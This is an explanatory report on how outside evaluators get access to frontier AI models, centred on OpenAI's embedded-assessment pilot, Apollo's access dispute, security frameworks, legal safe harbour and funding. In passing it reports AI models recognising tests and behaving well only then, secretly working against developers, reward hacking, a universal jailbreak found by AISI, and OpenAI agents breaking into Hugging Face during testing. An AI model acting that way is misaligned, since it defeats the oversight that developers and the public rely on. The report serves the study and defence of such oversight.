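A fuller kind of sampling also shows probabilities. Before a model picks each token of an answer, it gives every possible token a probability. Researchers who can see these can measure behaviour that is too rare to turn up in ordinary tests. If a model gives a certain harmful answer with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

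attempts = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A researcher needs about 300,000 attempts to be likely to see an answer that comes up once in 100,000 attempts. A researcher who can look up the probability of any token can instead calculate the answer's probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. This works only for wording the researcher has thought of.

Fine-tuning helps researchers find out what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. When a model refuses a task or does it badly, researchers may not be able to tell from the answer alone whether it lacks the ability. Further training on similar tasks can bring out an ability that doesn't appear with ordinary prompts.

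Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity for signs that it behaves well only because it recognises a test. The model's answers can't show this, because they would look the same either way. A pattern that appears during tests may be unrelated to the good behaviour, so researchers have to modify the model to find out, for example by suppressing the pattern and checking whether the model starts to misbehave.

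The last category includes the training data, versions of the model saved during training, and related models of different sizes. Without the data, outsiders often can't tell whether a model solved a test or had already seen the answers. They can use the saved versions to find when a fault first appeared and the related models to check whether it gets worse in larger models.

Bucknall and Trager found that sampling was enough for many of the tests in use in 2023, but that researchers had dropped some projects because they couldn't get access to suitable models. They recommend that companies build a service for trusted researchers. It would show probabilities, allow fine-tuning, and keep old models available so that others can repeat an experiment after a newer model comes out.

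Some of this access would also help competitors, who could use a model's probabilities and reasoning for distillation. A company that hides both to prevent copying also hides evidence that safety researchers need.

### The case for closing the gap

For several years, companies have let outsiders test models before release. OpenAI, for example, gave outside groups early versions of GPT-5 to test for abilities such as deception and hacking, according to the company's *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

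Such tests can leave important questions open. The UK's AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak that universally bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that AISI itself couldn't properly test the final version.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. First, a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model that worked against its developer could do damage in that time. Second, the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Third, a model may recognise that someone is testing it.

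Apollo, a nonprofit founded to study deceptive AI, wants outsiders to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo sells evaluation and monitoring services, so it would benefit from this. Its argument is still sound, because testing a released model can't show how the company used it before release.

### OpenAI's promise and its pilot

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". His promise followed a similar one by Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also came after details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test in July.

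Ten days later, OpenAI said that outsiders could assess its models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). The same day, it published principles for outside assessors, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

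OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November:

| Organisation | What it will assess | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |
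| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed access terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review some of OpenAI's private tests and many records of earlier training runs. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

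OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. OpenAI provides the computers and pays for computing, but Transluce takes no fee. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

The rules on publication are stricter than the rules on access. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to test. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

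Apollo agreed to similar terms. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the deal.

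Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, as Mowshowitz notes, since its main readers are the people whose models it studies. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests the company values its independence.

### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

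The rule about employees could matter more than the missing messages, because someone who knows about a problem may not want to report it if the company will learn about the conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

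The pilot doesn't keep Altman's promise, though a limited first trial is reasonable and nobody had forced OpenAI to run one. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

By early December, Apollo complained that it would not even get the access announced in November. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He said OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decisions during continuing talks (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

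OpenAI's announcement supports Apollo on one point, since OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural, for the first stage, along with monitoring systems and training data. Chen's reply does not rule out that OpenAI meant to start smaller and add more later, and the talks had not finished.

Apollo planned to check four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal such behaviour. With access to one part of one model's training, Apollo could find evidence against the first claim but couldn't confirm it for the rest of the training. It could learn almost nothing about internal use. Nightingale also judged the access insufficient to assess the claims.

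### What other developers allow

Anthropic promised employee-level access before OpenAI did. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which alarmed some people in the field, NPR reported. Outsiders had evidently learned something important about work inside the company, but this doesn't show that they had the same access as employees. One published assessment is also too little evidence to rank Anthropic above OpenAI on access.

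Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as partners in its *18 Month Update* (2024). The White House accord also requires all three companies to hire outside auditors. An auditor who checks that a company's controls work may not need a researcher's freedom to experiment.

Assessments that depend on a company's cooperation can also be too gentle. In early 2026, METR tested a shared method of assessing risk with several companies and avoided inviting comparisons between them. Readers therefore can't learn from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) which company is the most careful. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

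Open-weight developers give outsiders much more technical access. Anyone with the weights can see the model's output probabilities, fine-tune it, and inspect or change its internals, and the developer can't ask for redactions. But the weights don't reveal the training data, the company's procedures or the models it hasn't released. Outsiders know little about how DeepSeek or Moonshot uses its newest models internally, and the leading American companies may now be more open about this.

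Studying the largest open models also takes money. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In practice, that means three servers with eight chips each, which cost about $8,000 a week at $2 per chip-hour. Full fine-tuning would need several times as many chips.

### The security case for limits

Each additional person with deep access to a model gives a thief another way to steal it. If a company gives assessors the weights of a model it considers too dangerous to release, it has to trust their security as well as its own. Companies also have trade secrets to protect.

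Testing can be dangerous even when nobody steals anything. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet while outside evaluators were running cybersecurity tests on versions with reduced safeguards. One case involved AISI, which was running simulated attacks with internet access. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so keeping tests inside the company doesn't make them safe.

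The most detailed attempt to reconcile access with security comes from a task force at RUSI, a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and elsewhere. They distinguish six types of access, from querying a model to using its training data or the developer's computing systems. They then rate how much each type adds to seven risks:

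- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work has ended

The ratings help a company choose protections that fit the work. A researcher who only sends prompts needs less supervision than one who can copy the weights. Protections can be technical, procedural or contractual, and the framework assigns each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. Hurel and colleagues also want the field to adopt common names for levels of access, shared security standards and regular updates as threats change.

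OpenAI's pilot already follows some of this advice. Assessors work on the company's premises and use its devices, which makes theft harder without limiting what they can learn. Security is a weaker reason for the ban on publishing any results about internal models, because a finding that a model deceived its users needn't reveal anything that would help someone copy the model.

The framework has limits. Google supported the project, the ratings are expert judgements, and a company that doesn't want outside scrutiny can ignore them. The framework also leaves out open-weight models and access for government regulators.

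Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from companies, because a company that sees them can train its next model on them and make the test worthless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) proposes cryptography and special hardware to protect both sides. For example, a sealed computer could run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score. This would suit a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation, in which researchers need to read the answers and decide what to try next.

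### Legal protection

Researchers who test a closed model without a special agreement can lose their accounts, because companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A company may also mistake a researcher who collects many answers for a competitor doing distillation.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and an independent body, such as a university, would decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

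American law has changed little since then. In October 2024, the Library of Congress rejected a request to exempt this kind of research from the copyright law that bans bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office had concluded that most of the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own services, and that an exemption wouldn't fix those problems.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The code is voluntary, and it gives companies a lot of freedom to decide which evaluators are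 qualified and how much access is appropriate.

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, published a standard promise that AI companies can adopt to protect good-faith researchers. It covers only research on the systems of companies that have adopted it.

None of this protects a company's own employees. NPR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise to outside evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

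The order of events doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed them because of their views on evaluators. But the dispute could discourage other employees from talking to assessors, especially when the company has to know about the conversation. The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 may not cover a disagreement about how much access outsiders should have.

### Money and computing power

Outside researchers have much more money than they had a few years ago, but still very little compared with the leading companies. The table lists some of the larger and better-known funding sources.

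| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project, led by AISI (February 2026) | £27 million, about $36 million | Grants for alignment research; 60 in the first round |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving (February 2025) | About $40 million | Grants for technical safety research |
| US National Science Foundation and Nvidia (August 2025) | $152 million over five years | Fully open models for scientists, built by the nonprofit Ai2 |
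| Anthropic's fellowship (terms for early 2026) | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Four months of safety research per fellow |
| OpenAI's researcher access programme | Up to $1,000 in credits | Queries to OpenAI's models |

The smallest of these sums, $1,000, would pay for only eleven full runs of AISI's simulated network attack, at about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.5. An Anthropic fellow gets about $60,000 for computing over four months, which is enough for hundreds of these runs or for fine-tuning many smaller models.

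Ai2's funding helps researchers trace a model's behaviour back to its source. Unlike most developers of open-weight models, Ai2 publishes its training data and saved versions of its models from during training. But its models are well behind the frontier and may not have the faults that matter most in stronger ones.

Governments also provide computing power directly. The United States has a pilot programme that gives academics time on public and donated machines. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of about the same class as those DeepSeek used for V3. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, the whole machine could repeat V3's pretraining in about three weeks. A run the size of GPT-5's would occupy the whole machine for nearly 14 months.

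The Alignment Project's $36 million fund is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. If a training run costs $500 million, the whole fund would pay for about 7% of it, leaving nothing for the experiments that come first.

But most safety research doesn't require training a frontier model. Suppose two-thirds of the fund paid for researchers at $200,000 a year each, including overheads, and the rest rented chips at $2 an hour:

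$24 million ÷ $200,000 = 120 researchers for a year

$12 million ÷ $2 = 6 million chip-hours, or 50,000 per researcher

That would give each researcher nearly six chips running continuously. In one year, the fund could pay for a number of researchers equal to a fifth of the full-time technical safety researchers in the September 2025 headcount. The funded researchers could fine-tune models with tens of billions of parameters, look for signs of deception inside them, and repeat each other's experiments. By pooling their chips, they could also study Kimi K3.1 Pro.

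Outside researchers couldn't find out how the leading companies' reinforcement learning produces new faults, because that requires access to the companies' training runs or a comparable run of their own. More money would help them do their own run, but they would still need permission to access the companies' runs.

Outside researchers also need long-term funding. By December 2024, Apollo Research had worked with all three leading companies but was still looking for long-term donors who would give at least $1 million at a time, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising. An evaluator in that position may find it hard to refuse work from the companies it assesses. Transluce avoids part of this problem by taking no fee from OpenAI. Even the Alignment Project isn't fully independent of the companies, since OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund.
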